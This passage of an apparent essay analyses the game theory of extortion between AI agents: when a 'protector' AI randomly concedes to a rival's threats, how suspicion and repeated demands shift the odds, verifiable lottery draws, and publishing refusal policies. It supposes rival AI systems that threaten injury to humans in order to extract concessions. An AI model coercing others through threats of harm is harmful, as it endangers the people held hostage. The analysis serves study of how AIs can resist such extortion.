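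The safe chance of conceding is also lower if the rival suspects that the protector is a pretender. If a protector concedes 33 per cent of the time, even a slight suspicion raises the rival's overall estimate of the chance of a concession to one third. If the rival sees a 10 per cent chance that the protector is a pretender, the protector can concede no more than about 26 per cent of the time before that estimate reaches one third. If the rival sees a one-third chance, the protector can't safely concede at all.

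A concession also encourages the next threat. Suppose this protector concedes a quarter of the time, at random, which keeps the rival's estimate of the chance of a concession at 32.5 per cent. If the protector concedes to a threat, the rival's suspicion that it is a pretender rises from 10 to 31 per cent, because a pretender would certainly have conceded. The rival's estimate of the chance of another concession then rises to 48 per cent, which makes the next threat worthwhile even though the protector rolled the dice honestly.

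The protector can prevent this only if outsiders can verify the draw. Once the threat exists, both sides want the protector to concede, because the protector would lose less and the rival would gain, so if they ran the draw together, neither would have a reason to keep it honest. The number would have to come from a source that neither controls, such as a public lottery drawn after the threat, and a gate would have to carry out the result without letting the protector overrule it.

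The protector also has to roll only once. If it rolled again each time the rival repeated its demand, three attempts would raise the chance of a concession from one third to 70 per cent. Readers raised a similar problem with Samin's bargaining rule. One side could open with an outrageous offer and improve it a little after each rejection. Ignoring every later offer would stop this, but it would also rule out better offers made for honest reasons. Nobody in the discussion found a rule that allowed honest offers without inviting this tactic.

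The method does not resolve the symmetry between the two sides, because a rival that has already committed to making the threat will still make it, however small its average profit. Human operators may also find the method hard to accept, since it lets a lottery decide whether someone is hurt. Nobody had derived it from a formal decision theory either, and one reader recalled Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

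Randomising makes refusal a little easier to justify beforehand. A protector that always refuses does better than one that always concedes only if fewer than one rival in ten is reckless. If it concedes just under a third of the time, that threshold rises to one in seven, provided it faces no rivals that lose little by bluffing. Randomising would also suit Kokotajlo's two well-meaning AIs. If each sometimes accepted terms it thought unfair, their disagreement would lead to an occasional failed deal instead of a war.

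### Which side do the circumstances favour?

A protector is in a strong position when most rivals look before they commit, because it can refuse everyone and suffer only from the few that don't look. It also helps if many protectors refuse. A rival that commits to threatening every protector it meets, and loses 500 each time it carries out a threat, loses overall if more than two thirds of them refuse.

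Several rivals may make threats at once. Baumann considers extortionists who outbid one another with larger threats against the same target, and tentatively concludes that this would not work well for them. If ten rivals each demanded 1,000 and threatened the same injury to the same humans, conceding to all of them would be as bad for the protector as the injury. It would therefore have little reason to start conceding, although there would be a higher risk that one of them carried out the threat.

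The rival has the advantage if it loses little by making threats, if it gains something from the harm itself, or if the protector is known to make allowances for rivals that have already committed, do not look, or are out of control. It also benefits if the protector keeps its refusal policy secret until they first meet. The people designing rivals now cannot take into account a policy they have not heard of, and some of them may build in threats that no later proof will stop.

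A designer who could still change such a rival might do so after it had lost 500 a few times, but in the example the protector's side would lose 10,000 each time. That is a strong reason for developers to publish and demonstrate a refusal policy before rivals capable of serious threats exist, even if the first demonstrations fall well short of proof.
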